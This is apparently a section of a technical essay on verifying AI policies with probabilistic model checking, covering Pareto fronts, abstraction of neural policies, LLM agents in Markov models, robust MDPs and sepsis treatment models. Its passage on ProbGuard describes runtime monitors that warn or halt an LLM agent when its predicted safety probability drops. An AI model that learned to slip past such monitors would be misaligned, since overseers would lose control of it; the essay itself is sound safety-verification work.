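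The bottles model comes from research on AI safety. A person carries bottles from one place to another and has a 10 percent chance of dropping one at each step while holding more than one. The objectives are to deliver many bottles, break few and take few steps. Carrying one bottle at a time breaks none and is on the Pareto front, but the sampling algorithms are unlikely to find this policy or anything close to it, because it requires making the same choice in many states. If a policy had to choose "one bottle" over "two" in 40 states, a random policy would do so with a probability of about one in a trillion, and each experiment sampled fewer than 10,000 policies.

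This is a serious weakness if the purpose is to reveal value trade-offs, because the estimated front is most likely to omit policies that consistently avoid a harm. People who saw only that front might conclude that the agent cannot deliver bottles without some breakage.

Rare harms are also a problem because, as Andriushchenko and colleagues note, they can make simulation either impractically slow or inaccurate. In the bottles study, the most successful settings usually began with thousands of policies and only 30 runs of each. A harm that occurs once in a thousand runs has a 97 percent chance of not appearing in 30, so this first selection can hardly separate policies that carry such a risk from those that don't.

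### The number of values is also a limit

The exact tool ran for more than an hour on the small fruit tree in the table, which has only 317 states but six objectives. It solved the scheduling model, which has 10.7 million states and two objectives, in 15 minutes. The number of objectives can therefore limit the computation more than the number of states does.

The exact algorithm covers the front by trying different weights, and the number of possible weightings grows quickly with the number of objectives. If every weight is a multiple of one tenth, there are 11 ways to weight two objectives, 66 for three, 3,003 for six and 92,378 for ten. The algorithm chooses its weights more selectively than this, but each added objective still adds a dimension to the surface it has to cover. Some tools limit the number of objectives, to two in PRISM and three in MultiGain, an extension of PRISM for long-run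 averages.

One objective for each of the ten patients is therefore probably too many for an exact front. The modeller could combine the patients into groups, or set limits for most of them and compute a front for the rest. Both save time by settling a question about values in advance. A total for the whole ward again hides what happens to the patient by the door, and a fixed limit hides what would be gained or lost with a slightly different one. Simulation is less sensitive to the number of objectives because the same runs provide estimates for all of them, although some settings took more than ten minutes on the medium-sized fruit tree.

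### When a policy looks better than it is

*Evolutionary-Guided Synthesis of Verified Pareto-Optimal MDP Policies* (Gerasimou, Cámara and colleagues, 2022) presents EvoPoli, an evolutionary search program that builds on good policies instead of sampling policies at random. It treats a policy as a string of genes, one for each state that offers a choice. EvoPoli starts with 100 policies, creates new ones by exchanging genes between good policies or changing a few at random, and keeps those that no other policy dominates. A model checker computes each policy's values, so the results contain no sampling error, but the policy's Markov chain has to fit in memory. EvoPoli accepts any number of objectives, along with hard constraints.

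In tests on a remote-care service for patients and a robotic lander for ocean worlds, Gerasimou and colleagues report better and more varied sets of policies than PRISM and Storm produced. But these tools list the corners of the front, and if they have worked correctly, lotteries between those corners match or beat every other policy. The additional policies are like waiting on the ward in that they improve the choice only for people who reject lotteries.

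Each search evaluated 5,000 of the 10⁵⁰ to 10¹³⁸ possible policies. The true front was unknown, so the paper compared each result with a reference front made from the best policies that any of the methods had found. A policy that every method missed therefore did not affect the scores. Two versions of the search with equal budgets produced fronts of different quality, so at least one must have missed good policies.

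Gaps in the computed front can make the policy under review look closer to optimal than it is. Suppose that a hospital's robot is on time with probability 0.75 and wakes nobody with probability 0.75, and that the best policy a search finds is waiting, which achieves 0.80 on both. The hospital's policy then seems to fall short by five percentage points on each value. But the true front contains a lottery that is also on time with probability 0.75 and wakes nobody with probability 0.88, so the actual loss is 13 percentage points in the probability of waking nobody. If the search had missed waiting as well, the hospital's policy might have appeared to be on the front itself.

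An estimated front is therefore much better evidence that a policy is inefficient than that it is efficient. Finding one clearly better policy is enough to show that the hospital's is wasteful, but finding none may only mean that the search was too short. An operator who wants a policy to look efficient has no incentive to search for long, so a report that calls a policy nearly optimal should at least state how the search worked and how many policies it tried. Repeating the search with different random seeds is an easy check. D'Argenio and colleagues found that the seed alone could change the estimated front considerably.

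People can also suggest policies for the program to evaluate. A nurse might propose that the robot never enter the ward while the patient by the door is asleep. Random sampling would almost never produce a policy that always follows this rule, but a simulator can test such a policy as easily as any other.

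## Abstracting a learned policy

In the ward model, the robot had 50 possible positions and 20 battery levels. A real robot steers by continuous measurements such as distance, speed and angle. A policy learned from such measurements is usually a neural network that maps any combination of readings to an action, or to a probability for each action. There are infinitely many combinations, so the network can't be checked state by state. Rounding the readings to a grid doesn't help much, because six readings with a thousand levels each still give 10¹⁸ combinations, and the network may behave differently between two neighbouring grid points than at either of them.

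A model checker therefore needs an *abstraction*, a finite model in which each state stands for many real ones.

### What an abstraction has to preserve

A probability computed on the abstraction holds exactly for the original if the merged states are *bisimilar*, meaning they have the same labels and, under every action, the same probabilities of moving into each group of merged states. The policy must also assign the same action probabilities to states that are merged. Learned policies in continuous environments rarely meet these conditions exactly, so most methods allow some deviation and aim to bound the resulting error.

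An abstraction can be exact for one value and useless for another. Suppose the robot chooses only between the ward route and the service corridor, and a sensor at the ward door now shows whether the patient near the route is asleep. The patient is asleep half the time. Driving past a sleeping patient still wakes them with probability 0.8, while taking the corridor wakes somebody with probability 0.05 whether or not the patient is asleep. A considerate policy takes the corridor when the patient is asleep and the ward route when the patient is awake. An inconsiderate policy does the opposite.

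Both policies take each route half the time, so both are on time with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.825. If an engineer merges "patient asleep" and "patient awake" into one state, the merged model gives driving through the ward the average probability of waking somebody, 0.40, and each policy appears to choose between the two routes at random with equal probability.

| Policy | On time, both models | Nobody woken, full model | Nobody woken, merged model |
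|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate | 0.825 | 0.975 | 0.775 |
| Inconsiderate | 0.825 | 0.575 | 0.775 |

The merged model gives the same probability of leaving everyone asleep for two policies whose actual probabilities differ by 40 percentage points. An engineer who tested the model on punctuality would find no error.

Fitting the merged model to the robot's own records makes it accurate for the recorded policy, but it can still be wrong for others. Whenever the considerate robot drove through the ward, the patient it passed was already awake, so the fitted model contains no wakings on that route. It gives the correct 0.975 for the considerate policy. But a planner using this model to find a better policy would send the robot through the ward every night. The model would correctly predict 0.95 for punctuality, but it would predict 1.00 for quiet when the actual value would be 0.60.

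### Regions with bounds

One way to control the error is to divide the continuous space into regions and compute upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs in each. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this for networks that choose actions probabilistically. Their method needs the network's weights, equations for how the environment responds to each action, the possible starting states, the failure states and the number of steps to analyse.

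1. For each region and each action, an optimisation program finds the highest and lowest score that the network can give the action anywhere in the region. The network converts scores into probabilities, so limits on the scores give limits on the probabilities.
2. If an action's probability varies too much within a region, the program splits the region and tries again.
3. The program works out which regions can follow and builds an *interval MDP*, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single one.
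4. The model checker assumes the worst choice within every range at every step and computes the probability of failure.

For example, the score for "drive on" might lie between 1 and 2 in one region, and the score for "wait" between 0 and 0.5. The network calculates the probability of an action by raising e to that action's score and dividing the result by the sum of the same quantity for both actions. The probability of "drive on" is highest, at 0.88, when its score is 2 and the score for "wait" is 0. It is lowest, at 0.62, when the scores are 1 and 0.5. The region may not contain a state with either combination of scores, so this range may be wider than the range of probabilities the network actually produces there.

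Bacci and Parker prove that the true probability of failure within the given number of steps is never higher than the computed one. They tested the method on a bouncing ball, a car following another car, and a pendulum that must stay upright, using networks with two hidden layers of at most 64 units. Within a three-hour limit, they could usually analyze no more than 20 steps for the ball, seven for the car and six for the pendulum. The largest abstraction had 24,184 states.

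The choice of regions strongly affects how good the bound is. These are some of the results for the car, where failure means hitting the car in front within seven steps. "Spread" is the most that an action's probability is allowed to vary within a region. "Reuse" means that when a region lies inside an earlier one, the program uses the earlier one instead to save time.

| Shape of regions | Spread | Reuse | Bound on failure | Minutes |
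|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.50 | Yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Rectangles | 0.50 | No | 0.17 | 64 |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | No | 0.040 | 176 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 |

All four bounds are correct, so the true probability is at most 0.031 and the first bound, 0.62, is at least twenty times too high. Someone who saw only that bound might reject a fairly safe policy. Upper bounds are also awkward for comparing values, because they can show that a policy is safe enough but not that it is dangerous or does more harm than it needs to. A policy with a bound of 0.17 may still be safer than one with a bound of 0.04.

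According to *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), an earlier method by Bacci and Parker also builds a finite MDP from the network, but without the probability ranges that stochastic policies need.

*COOL-MC*, the tool that builds a trained network's Markov chain state by state, offers a simpler abstraction for models that are already finite. The user picks one feature, such as a taxi's fuel level, and groups some of its values, for example 8, 9 and 10. In each state, the tool allows every action the network would choose for any fuel level in the group. A state may now allow several actions, so the result is an MDP again, and Storm computes the lowest and highest probability of the property. The network's own policy is one of those the MDP allows, so its true probability lies between these bounds.

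If the hospital ignored the sleep sensor in this way, both routes would be available in both states. The tool would return a range of 0.575 to 0.975 for the probability that nobody wakes, which is far less misleading than the merged model's 0.775. For punctuality, it would return 0.70 to 0.95, although the true value is 0.825. The method therefore fails by being imprecise, and the ranges widen as the groups grow. It also doesn't save memory, because the states still contain the exact fuel level. The taxi model in the tests had 8,576 states.

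### Learning a small model and a simpler policy

The methods above need a description of the environment. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, start instead with a trained policy and the ability to run it. They record runs of the policy and use them to train an encoder, a network that turns each real state into a short string of bits. Each string is one state of a small MDP, and the same training produces the MDP's transition probabilities and a simpler policy that takes only the bits as input. Standard model checkers can then analyse the small MDP.

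The encoder must reserve some of the bits for the labels, so two states with different labels can never share a string. This prevents the merged state from the ward only if someone has made "patient asleep" a label.

To measure how well the small model fits, Delgrange and colleagues compare its probabilities for the next abstract state with those of the real environment. Let L be the average difference over the states that the simpler policy visits. Then the average error in the probability of reaching a target is at most

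γL / (1 − γ)

where γ is a discount factor just below 1. Discounting means that reaching the target after t steps counts as γᵗ instead of 1, so the bound says little about events in the distant future. With γ at 0.99, an L of 0.001 limits the error to 0.099. An L of 0.01 limits it to 0.99, which is almost no information about a probability.

Measuring L directly would require many trials from the same state, so the paper uses a larger quantity instead, the average of one minus the probability that the model assigned to the abstract state that came next. About 22,000 steps are enough to estimate this average to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence. However, it is large wherever the environment itself is random. If every move succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, even a perfect model scores 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the bound is about 47. The guarantee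 is most useful where the next abstract state is nearly predictable, which is a serious restriction for a method meant for probabilistic systems.

The bound also holds only on average. For any two states that share a string, the limit on their difference is inversely proportional to how often the policy visits them. A state visited once in 10,000 steps multiplies that limit by at least 10,000, so the bound guarantees almost nothing about rare situations, including those in which rare harms occur.

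Training can also leave the encoder using too few abstract states. In a test in which a cart balances a pole, the encoder used only two when trained on examples drawn uniformly from the recorded runs. Delgrange and colleagues prevented this by drawing examples more often from abstract states the encoder rarely used.

Finally, the guarantee covers only the simpler policy, so a hospital that checks that policy and then installs the original network has no guarantee about how the network will behave.

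### Trees and finite-state controllers

The same choice between the copy and the original arises if the copy is a decision tree. A tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the battery is below 20 percent and whether the patient is asleep, and each path through the questions ends in an action. An engineer produces one by recording the network's actions in many states and fitting a tree to them. People can read a small tree, and if the environment is finite, a model checker can compute the tree's consequences exactly.

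None of this automatically applies to the network. If the tree agrees with the network on 99 percent of decisions and the robot makes 50 decisions a night, they will disagree at least once on about 40 percent of nights, assuming the disagreements are random. But the disagreements may cluster in unusual situations, where there were few examples to learn from. Delgrange and colleagues note that earlier work on trees extracted from deep networks gave no guarantee of the abstraction's quality.

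This is a good argument for installing the tree itself. The hospital may lose some performance, but a model checker can compute the loss on each value, and the staff can decide whether a readable policy is worth it.

Such a tree has no memory. Some networks carry a list of numbers from one step to the next, so their choices can depend on earlier events. A model checker can handle an equivalent called a *finite-state controller*, a policy with a fixed number of memory states, which might record, for example, whether the robot has already passed the bed by the door. Delgrange and colleagues mention a method for obtaining such controllers by sorting a network's internal numbers into a finite set of groups. The model checker then has to cover every combination of a real state and a memory state. With eight memory states, the ward model would grow from about one million states to about eight million.

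PAYNT, one of the tools that Andriushchenko and colleagues surveyed, searches directly for finite-state controllers for agents that cannot observe the complete state, without using a network.

### A camera with known error rates

In many robots, a neural network recognises what is in front of the camera, and ordinary software decides what to do about it. A model checker can then represent the network by how often it is wrong, without analysing its internal workings.

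Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, present DeepDECS, a method for this situation. It combines verification of the network with Markov models in which the network's mistakes are chance events, and searches for Pareto-optimal controllers that use the imperfect network.

On the ward, suppose that a camera replaces the perfect sleep sensor. In tests on labelled images, it recognises a sleeping patient with probability 0.9, and it mistakes a patient who is awake for a sleeper with probability 0.2. The controller takes the corridor if the camera reports a sleeper and the ward otherwise. The robot then drives past a sleeper on 5 percent of nights and past a patient who is awake on 40 percent, and it takes the corridor on the remaining 55 percent. This gives

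on time = 0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.70 = 0.8125

somebody woken = 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.0675

so nobody wakes with probability 0.9325. The perfect sensor gave 0.825 and 0.975. Without any sensor, a lottery between the two routes that is equally punctual leaves everyone asleep with probability 0.79. The calculation therefore shows what the camera is worth to the patients, and what a better one would add.

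Checking individual images can improve the result further. If small changes to an image would not alter the camera's output, that output may be more reliable, and the model can use a separate error rate for such images. A controller could then drive through the ward only when the camera reports that a patient is awake and the image passes the check.

The controller is optimal only for the error rates in the model, which are estimates from a set of test images. The errors may also be correlated. If the camera takes five pictures of a sleeping patient and each is misclassified independently with probability 0.1, all five are wrong once in 100,000 cases. But if a patient sleeps with half-open eyes, all five pictures may be misclassified for the same reason, so the true figure could be close to one in ten.

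The error rates can also change, for instance when the hospital dims its lights. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) describes an extension that detects such changes, retrains the recognition network, measures its errors again and computes new settings for the controller. A second copy of the software does this in the background, so the robot can keep running.

### Language models inside a formal model

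When Gross and colleagues checked small open language models with Storm, each result applied only to the combination of the language model, the wording of the prompt, and the parser that finds an action in the answer. Changing the prompt's wording therefore creates a new policy, which needs a new chain.

The parser can influence the results, because the method uses a default action when the language model gives an invalid answer. In a test with a taxi that must not run out of fuel, the smallest language model gave two invalid answers in a chain of only six states. The probability of running out of fuel was 0, but the default action may be partly responsible. The prompt also mentioned only the taxi's position, its fuel and the location of the petrol station, so the policy couldn't take a waiting passenger into account, whatever values the language model might otherwise show.

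The main practical limit is the language model's response time. The largest completed chain, for a simple stock market, had 691 states and took 678 seconds, or about one second per state. A model that reasons at length before it answers took more than four hours for 17 states and exceeded the five-hour limit on the stock market. At one second per state, the ward model could take up to 12 days, although faster hardware and parallel queries would shorten this.

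*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) treats text generation as a Markov chain and checks it with PRISM. This accounts for the randomness in a language model's choice of words, which fixed seeds remove. The difficulty is the number of possible texts, which is about 3.5 billion even with only three candidates for each of 20 words.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, describes a much more cautious approach. The engineer builds the model in advance and treats the language model as an oracle that might give any answer. The model checker then computes the worst case over all possible choices. With the perfect sleep sensor and the two routes, the robot would be on time with probability at least 0.70 and would wake nobody with probability at least 0.575. These proved bounds still hold if the prompt, memory or language model changes,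 provided that the agent can take only the modelled actions. But they are the same for the considerate and the inconsiderate policy, so they show how much harm is possible in these surroundings but not how the agent weighs its values.

### Markov chains from logged behaviour

Most agents built on language models work in environments for which nobody has written an MDP. Researchers therefore estimate a Markov chain from records of what the agent did. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei et al., 2025) uses this approach to predict dangerous situations in a simulated household. In its example, an agent must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method describes each moment by whether three yes-or-no statements, or *predicates*, are true: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, and the time limit has passed. This gives at most eight abstract states, and the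 transition probabilities are estimated from frequencies in the records. The agent went from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on, in the kitchen" in 31 of 184 cases, so the estimated probability of that transition is 0.17.

If the agent visited a state only three times and never reached danger from it, the observed frequency of danger is 0, which is too optimistic. Wang, Wei and colleagues add one imaginary observation of every possible transition. With four possible next states, one of them dangerous, the estimated risk becomes 1/7, or 14 percent. When data are sparse, much of the computed risk can therefore come from this correction.

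With enough recorded runs, the computed probability is statistically guaranteed to be close to the true one. For the household agents, getting within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The experiments used 30 for each task, so their probabilities are estimates without that guarantee. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee would not cover errors from badly chosen predicates. If an engineer forgot the predicate "patient asleep", the model would still merge states where the patient is asleep with states where the patient is awake, however many runs were recorded.

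The estimates were good enough to prevent accidents. While the agent works, the software looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe. If that probability falls below a threshold, the software halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
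| Warning below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Halt below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |

These figures come from actual runs in the simulator and show a trade-off between safety and usefulness. Halting the agent below 0.5 can be discarded as an option, since warning it below 0.9 is both safer and more useful.

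Wang, Wei and colleagues also tried the method on driving software that contains no language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and gave warnings between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. At 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but every safe test also triggered an alarm. A computed probability like this may work well as an alarm signal once somebody has tuned the threshold, but reading it as the actual chance of a crash would be risky.

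*ATLAS* (2026) automates more of the procedure. It uses a language model to guide how it groups an agent's recorded steps into abstract states, then learns a probabilistic automaton from those states. This saves work, but people who rely on the result should check whether the groups separate the situations they care about.

Combining several estimated risks requires similar caution. Suppose an agent leaks a patient's record only if two filters both miss it, and each misses 10 percent of such cases. If the misses are independent, the risk is 1 percent, but if both filters miss the same cases, it is 10 percent. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) computes the highest risk compatible with the known probabilities and warns that methods that assume independence can severely underestimate it. The result is a proved bound, but it is only as accurate as the input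 probabilities.

### Memory and changed prompts

Agents based on language models usually reread their earlier steps, but the states of a fitted chain may leave those steps out. Suppose the hospital's robot keeps notes, and in half of the months they contain a nurse's complaint about noise. In those months the robot takes the corridor every night, and in the others it takes the ward route every night. A chain whose states leave out the notes gives each route a probability of 0.5 every night. It puts the probability that nobody wakes at 0.775, which is correct for a single night. For ten quiet nights in a row in the same month, it gives 0.775¹⁰, or about 0.08. The true probability is 0.5 × 0.60¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.30.

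*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves the general rule behind this example. If several attempts share a hidden condition, the chance that all of them succeed is at least as high as the formula for independent attempts gives, and the chance that at least one succeeds is no higher than the formula gives. A large gap between the observed and calculated figures therefore suggests that something is missing from the state.

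The paper also presents TraceToChain, a program that fits a chain to an agent's records and tests whether the chain is adequate. One test checks whether knowing the previous state as well as the present one improves the predictions. Another compares the finishing times of successful runs with those the chain predicts. A chain can reproduce how long an agent takes and still misrepresent how it behaves. In 15 sets of artificial records from a process with a longer memory, the timing test detected no problem, while the memory test rejected all 15.

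On artificial records generated by seven Markov chains, the program's estimates of the probability of success within a given number of steps were off by at most 0.053. This shows that the fitting works when its assumptions hold, but whether real agents' records satisfy them remains to be tested. The program also gives an uncertainty range for each probability, and these ranges are wide for rarely visited states. For one such state, the estimated chance of succeeding at the next step was 0.057, with a range from 0.007 to 0.153.

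If the relevant memory is small, an engineer can add it to the state. One extra bit for "the notes contain a complaint" would correct the ten-night figure and only double the number of states. Free text has too many possible contents to list this way, so the engineer has to guess which parts matter.

A changed prompt is harder to handle because the old records then describe a different policy. ProbGuard has this problem because it learns its chain from runs before deployment and doesn't update it, even though each warning changes the agent's prompt. After the first warning, the computed probabilities still describe an agent that has received no warnings.

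## When the model of the world is uncertain

The results for the hospital robot's ward route depend on the 0.8 probability that the robot wakes a sleeping patient as it passes. A model checker takes this number as given, so if the number is wrong, the computed probability of a quiet night can be wrong even when the computation contains no mistakes.

### Where the probabilities come from

According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the probabilities in a robot's model usually represent factors such as the presence of people, noisy sensors, unreliable communication and faulty hardware. Modellers estimate these probabilities by counting events in records, asking experts or running a simulator. Records are limited, experts disagree, and simulators contain assumed numbers of their own.

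The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance, such as whether a patient wakes tonight, which no amount of data will settle in advance. More data may reduce the second, which is ignorance of the probabilities, such as whether the patient's probability of waking is 0.7 or 0.9. An ordinary MDP represents only the first kind.

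Reducing this ignorance takes a lot of data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, requires about 185 observed passes to place the probability within 0.1 of the observed frequency with 95 percent confidence, and about 740 to place it within 0.05. Small errors can also accumulate along a path. A robot that gets through each of 20 doorways with probability 0.99 completes its route with probability 0.82, but if the true figure is 0.98 per doorway, that drops to 0.67.

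Suppose the staff know only that the robot wakes a sleeper with probability w, which is between 0.7 and 0.9. A patient near the route is asleep half the time, so the robot wakes no one on the ward route with probability 1 − 0.5w. Assume the corridor's figures are known, and a waiting robot passes a sleeper half as often as one that drives straight through.

| Chance of waking a sleeper (w) | Ward route: nobody woken | Least ratio of weights it implies | Best chance of waking nobody if on time with probability 0.85 |
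|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 1.4 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 1.6 | 0.71 |

The third column shows how much more punctuality must count than quiet for the ward route to have the highest weighted sum. The single figure of 1.4 is now a range from 1.2 to 1.6, although nothing about the robot or its managers has changed.

### Intervals and worst cases

The *interval MDPs* that Bacci and Parker used to allow for the errors of an abstraction, with a range of probabilities for each transition, can also represent a lack of data. A *robust MDP* is more general, because its set of allowed probabilities can have other shapes and can link one probability to another. In both, researchers imagine an opponent called nature, who picks the allowed probabilities that are worst for the agent. The best worst-case value comes from value iteration with one extra step:

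x(s) ← maxₐ [ r(s, a) + min Σ P(s′) · x(s′) ]

where the minimum covers every distribution P that the ranges for s and a allow.

For intervals, this minimum is easy to find. Suppose the robot next meets a clear ward with probability 0.5 to 0.8, a delay with probability 0.1 to 0.3, or a breakdown with probability 0.05 to 0.2, and that its chances of being on time after these outcomes are 1, 0.5 and 0, respectively. The three lower limits add up to 0.65. Assigning the remaining 0.35 to the worst outcomes first raises the probability of a breakdown to 0.2 and of a delay to 0.3. The robot is then on time with probability 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. Assigning it to the best outcomes first gives the optimistic value, 0.875.

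Each action in an interval MDP has its own independent ranges, so the model allows the patients to be light sleepers when the robot drives through and heavy sleepers when it waits. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes that linking such ranges makes the results less conservative but harder to compute. Suilen and colleagues report that evaluating a policy takes polynomial time with independent ranges, but is NP-hard in general when the uncertainties in different states are linked. PRISM and Storm both support basic interval MDPs.

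*Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues, 2017) extends the computation to several objectives. A point is on the robust Pareto front only if a single policy guarantees all of its values for all the allowed probabilities, and no other guaranteed point dominates it. In the paper's small example, one action earns a reward of 3 and reaches a target with probability 1/3 to 2/3. Another earns 1 and reaches it with probability 2/5 to 3/5. The robust front runs from (1/3, 3) to (2/5, 1), so both actions are on it. If the true probabilities were at the top of their ranges, the first action would be better on both objectives.

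Hahn and colleagues' larger case is a robot that must reach a target among obstacles without travelling too far. The model has 204 states, one for nearly every cell of a grid, and it uses ranges because the robot may start from anywhere within a cell. They picked three points on the front. The first guarantees arrival with probability 0.95 and an expected distance of at most 50, and the robot takes a long route through open space. The third guarantees arrival with probability only 0.66 but limits the expected distance to 25, and the robot tries a narrow passage. Under the second (0.90 and 45), the robot chooses at random between these two approaches. The results of 500 simulated runs of each policy were consistent with the guarantees. The computation took a few seconds on a laptop, although the general problem is PSPACE-hard.

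A robust point lists a separate guaranteed value for each objective, and these values may never occur together. Suppose an action leads to either a late delivery or a woken patient, each with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The guarantee is 0.4 for punctuality and 0.4 for quiet, but whenever one is at 0.4, the other is at 0.6. The algorithm in the 2017 paper can report false guarantees in such cases. For each set of weights, it finds the probabilities that are worst for the weighted sum and uses them to compute every objective. With equal weights, the sum here is the same for all allowed probabilities, so the algorithm may return 0.6 and 0.4 as if both were guaranteed. Computing the worst case of each objective separately for the final policy would catch the error.

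### Formulas and sampled worlds

A *parametric* model keeps the unknown quantities as symbols, so the result for a fixed policy is a formula. If q is the probability that a patient near the route is asleep and w is the probability that a sleeping patient wakes, the ward route wakes no one with probability 1 − qw. At q = 0.5 and w = 0.8, an error of 0.1 in w changes the result by 0.05, while an error of 0.1 in q changes it by 0.08. If both are equally uncertain, the hospital learns more about the result by measuring how often patients are asleep than by measuring how easily they wake.

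Formulas also show how the results of different policies depend on the same unknown quantity, which separate intervals don't. The lottery that takes the ward route on 40 percent of nights leaves everyone asleep with probability 0.97 − 0.2w, and waiting does so with probability 1 − 0.25w. Over the range of w, the lottery gives 0.79 to 0.83 and waiting gives 0.775 to 0.825, so the intervals overlap almost completely. But w is the same for both policies because the patients are the same, and the lottery's probability is higher by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points throughout that range.

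When the agent's policy has not been fixed, the best policy can change with the unknown quantities. Different ranges of values then need different formulas, and these soon become unmanageable. *Scenario methods* instead draw values for the unknown quantities at random and solve an ordinary model for each draw. Suilen and colleagues give the example of a drone in uncertain weather, where historical records supply a distribution of conditions and the aim is to find how likely the drone is to be able to fly safely on a random day. The answer depends on whether the operator sees the weather before choosing a policy or needs one policy for all conditions.

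*Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (Chi, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage method that applies sampling to several requirements at once.

1. For each requirement, Storm computes the exact or nearly exact value at sampled settings of the unknown quantities. The program fits a simple polynomial to these values and adds a safety margin. Wherever the result crosses the requirement's limit, the setting belongs to a candidate region for violations.
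2. The tester draws new settings at random and checks them against the polynomials, which is cheap. Storm then confirms whether each hit is a real violation.

The paper calculates how many random tests are enough to bring the expected number of requirements with undiscovered violations below a target. If one test exposes a violation of requirement j with probability at least aⱼ, then after k tests that number is at most Σ (1 − aⱼ)ᵏ. For a data-transmission protocol with two requirements, the proved lower bounds aⱼ were 0.257 and 0.307. The sum is 0.106 after nine tests and 0.077 after ten, so ten tests are enough to meet the target of 0.1.

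Chi and colleagues tested ten families of protocols and similar systems, with 28 requirements in total. To count the violations that the candidate regions missed, they drew 256 new settings and checked every requirement exactly. They found no missed violations for 27 of the requirements, which limits the probability of a missed violation to 0.031 per random setting. They found one for the remaining requirement, where the limit is 0.041. All 28 limits hold simultaneously with 97.5 percent confidence. The testing budgets ranged from 9 to 13 tests.

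These probabilities assume that settings are drawn uniformly from a chosen range rather than measured in real use. A hospital would have to replace the uniform distribution with one based on what it knows about its wards. The analysis also assumes a separate worst-case policy for each requirement, so it can show that punctuality and quiet are each at risk, but not how much of one a policy must give up to protect the other. This limitation does not apply to a single fixed policy, which has no choices left to vary.

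### Treatments that doctors rarely gave

For the sepsis model, built from about 17,000 patient records, Choudhary and colleagues accepted a treatment in a given state only if doctors had used it there at least about 20 times. The earlier model they built on required only 5. With five cases, a treatment that helps half of all patients has a 1 in 32 chance of appearing to help all five. There are 17,900 combinations of state and treatment, so some flukes are almost certain, and a planner that searches for the highest value tends to select them. Twenty cases make such flukes less likely, but the estimates are still imprecise. If 16 of 20 patients improve, the true probability of improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.94.

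Learning algorithms have made this mistake with sepsis records. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) reports that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. None of the sickest patients in the records had gone untreated, so the algorithm rated that untried option above treatments with known poor results. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) cites a similar finding, in which common treatments for severely ill patients had consistently low values and rare ones had high but noisy values.

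Evaluating a policy on old records may not expose the problem. The usual method gives most weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy would. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) explains that a policy that never treats critical patients can score misleadingly well, because doctors rarely withhold treatment from them. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply to critics of an earlier treatment policy, concedes that little can be inferred where the policy and the doctors differ.

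Choudhary and colleagues replace rare treatments with accepted ones to avoid flukes. If a policy prescribed a rare and dangerous dose, its survival figure would therefore be that of ordinary care. A modeller can check for this by labelling the states in which the policy's choice triggers a replacement and computing P=? [ F replaced ], the probability of reaching one. If that probability is high, the survival figure describes a different policy from the one under review.

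Intervals make the uncertainty about rare treatments more visible. Suppose 80 percent of 1,000 patients survived after one treatment and nine of ten survived after another. Hoeffding's inequality puts the lower limits on the survival rates at about 0.76 and 0.47, so a robust planner picks the first treatment. The drawback is that the planner will also reject a rare treatment that really is better, until someone collects more data on it.

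Model checking computes exact probabilities from a model whose transition probabilities are themselves estimates. The trained policy's survival figure of 0.8751 therefore includes the errors in those estimates but doesn't show their size. This weakens the contrast Gross draws between model checking and statistical estimates of a policy's value, which vary with the sample. Choudhary and colleagues rebuilt the model with 30 different random seeds for the clustering and found no significant differences. That is reassuring about the clustering, but all 30 versions used the same patients, so the test doesn't show how much the results would change with a different sample.

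### What intervals leave out

More data narrows an interval but doesn't correct for a missing variable. Suppose that half the patients in one state of the model look worse to the doctor, although their records are the same as everyone else's. A drug raises survival from 50 to 60 percent for these patients and from 90 to 95 percent for the rest. Doctors give it to 80 percent of the worse half and 20 percent of the others. In the records, 67 percent of treated patients survive and 82 percent of untreated ones, so the drug looks harmful. But survival would be 77.5 percent if everyone received it and 70 percent if nobody did. With a million records, the interval for survival with the drug would be narrow, centered near 67 percent, and would exclude the true value of 77.5 percent.

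*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) concludes that if doctors know more about their patients than the records show, they will probably achieve better outcomes than the learned policy, even when the model gives the doctors a lower value.

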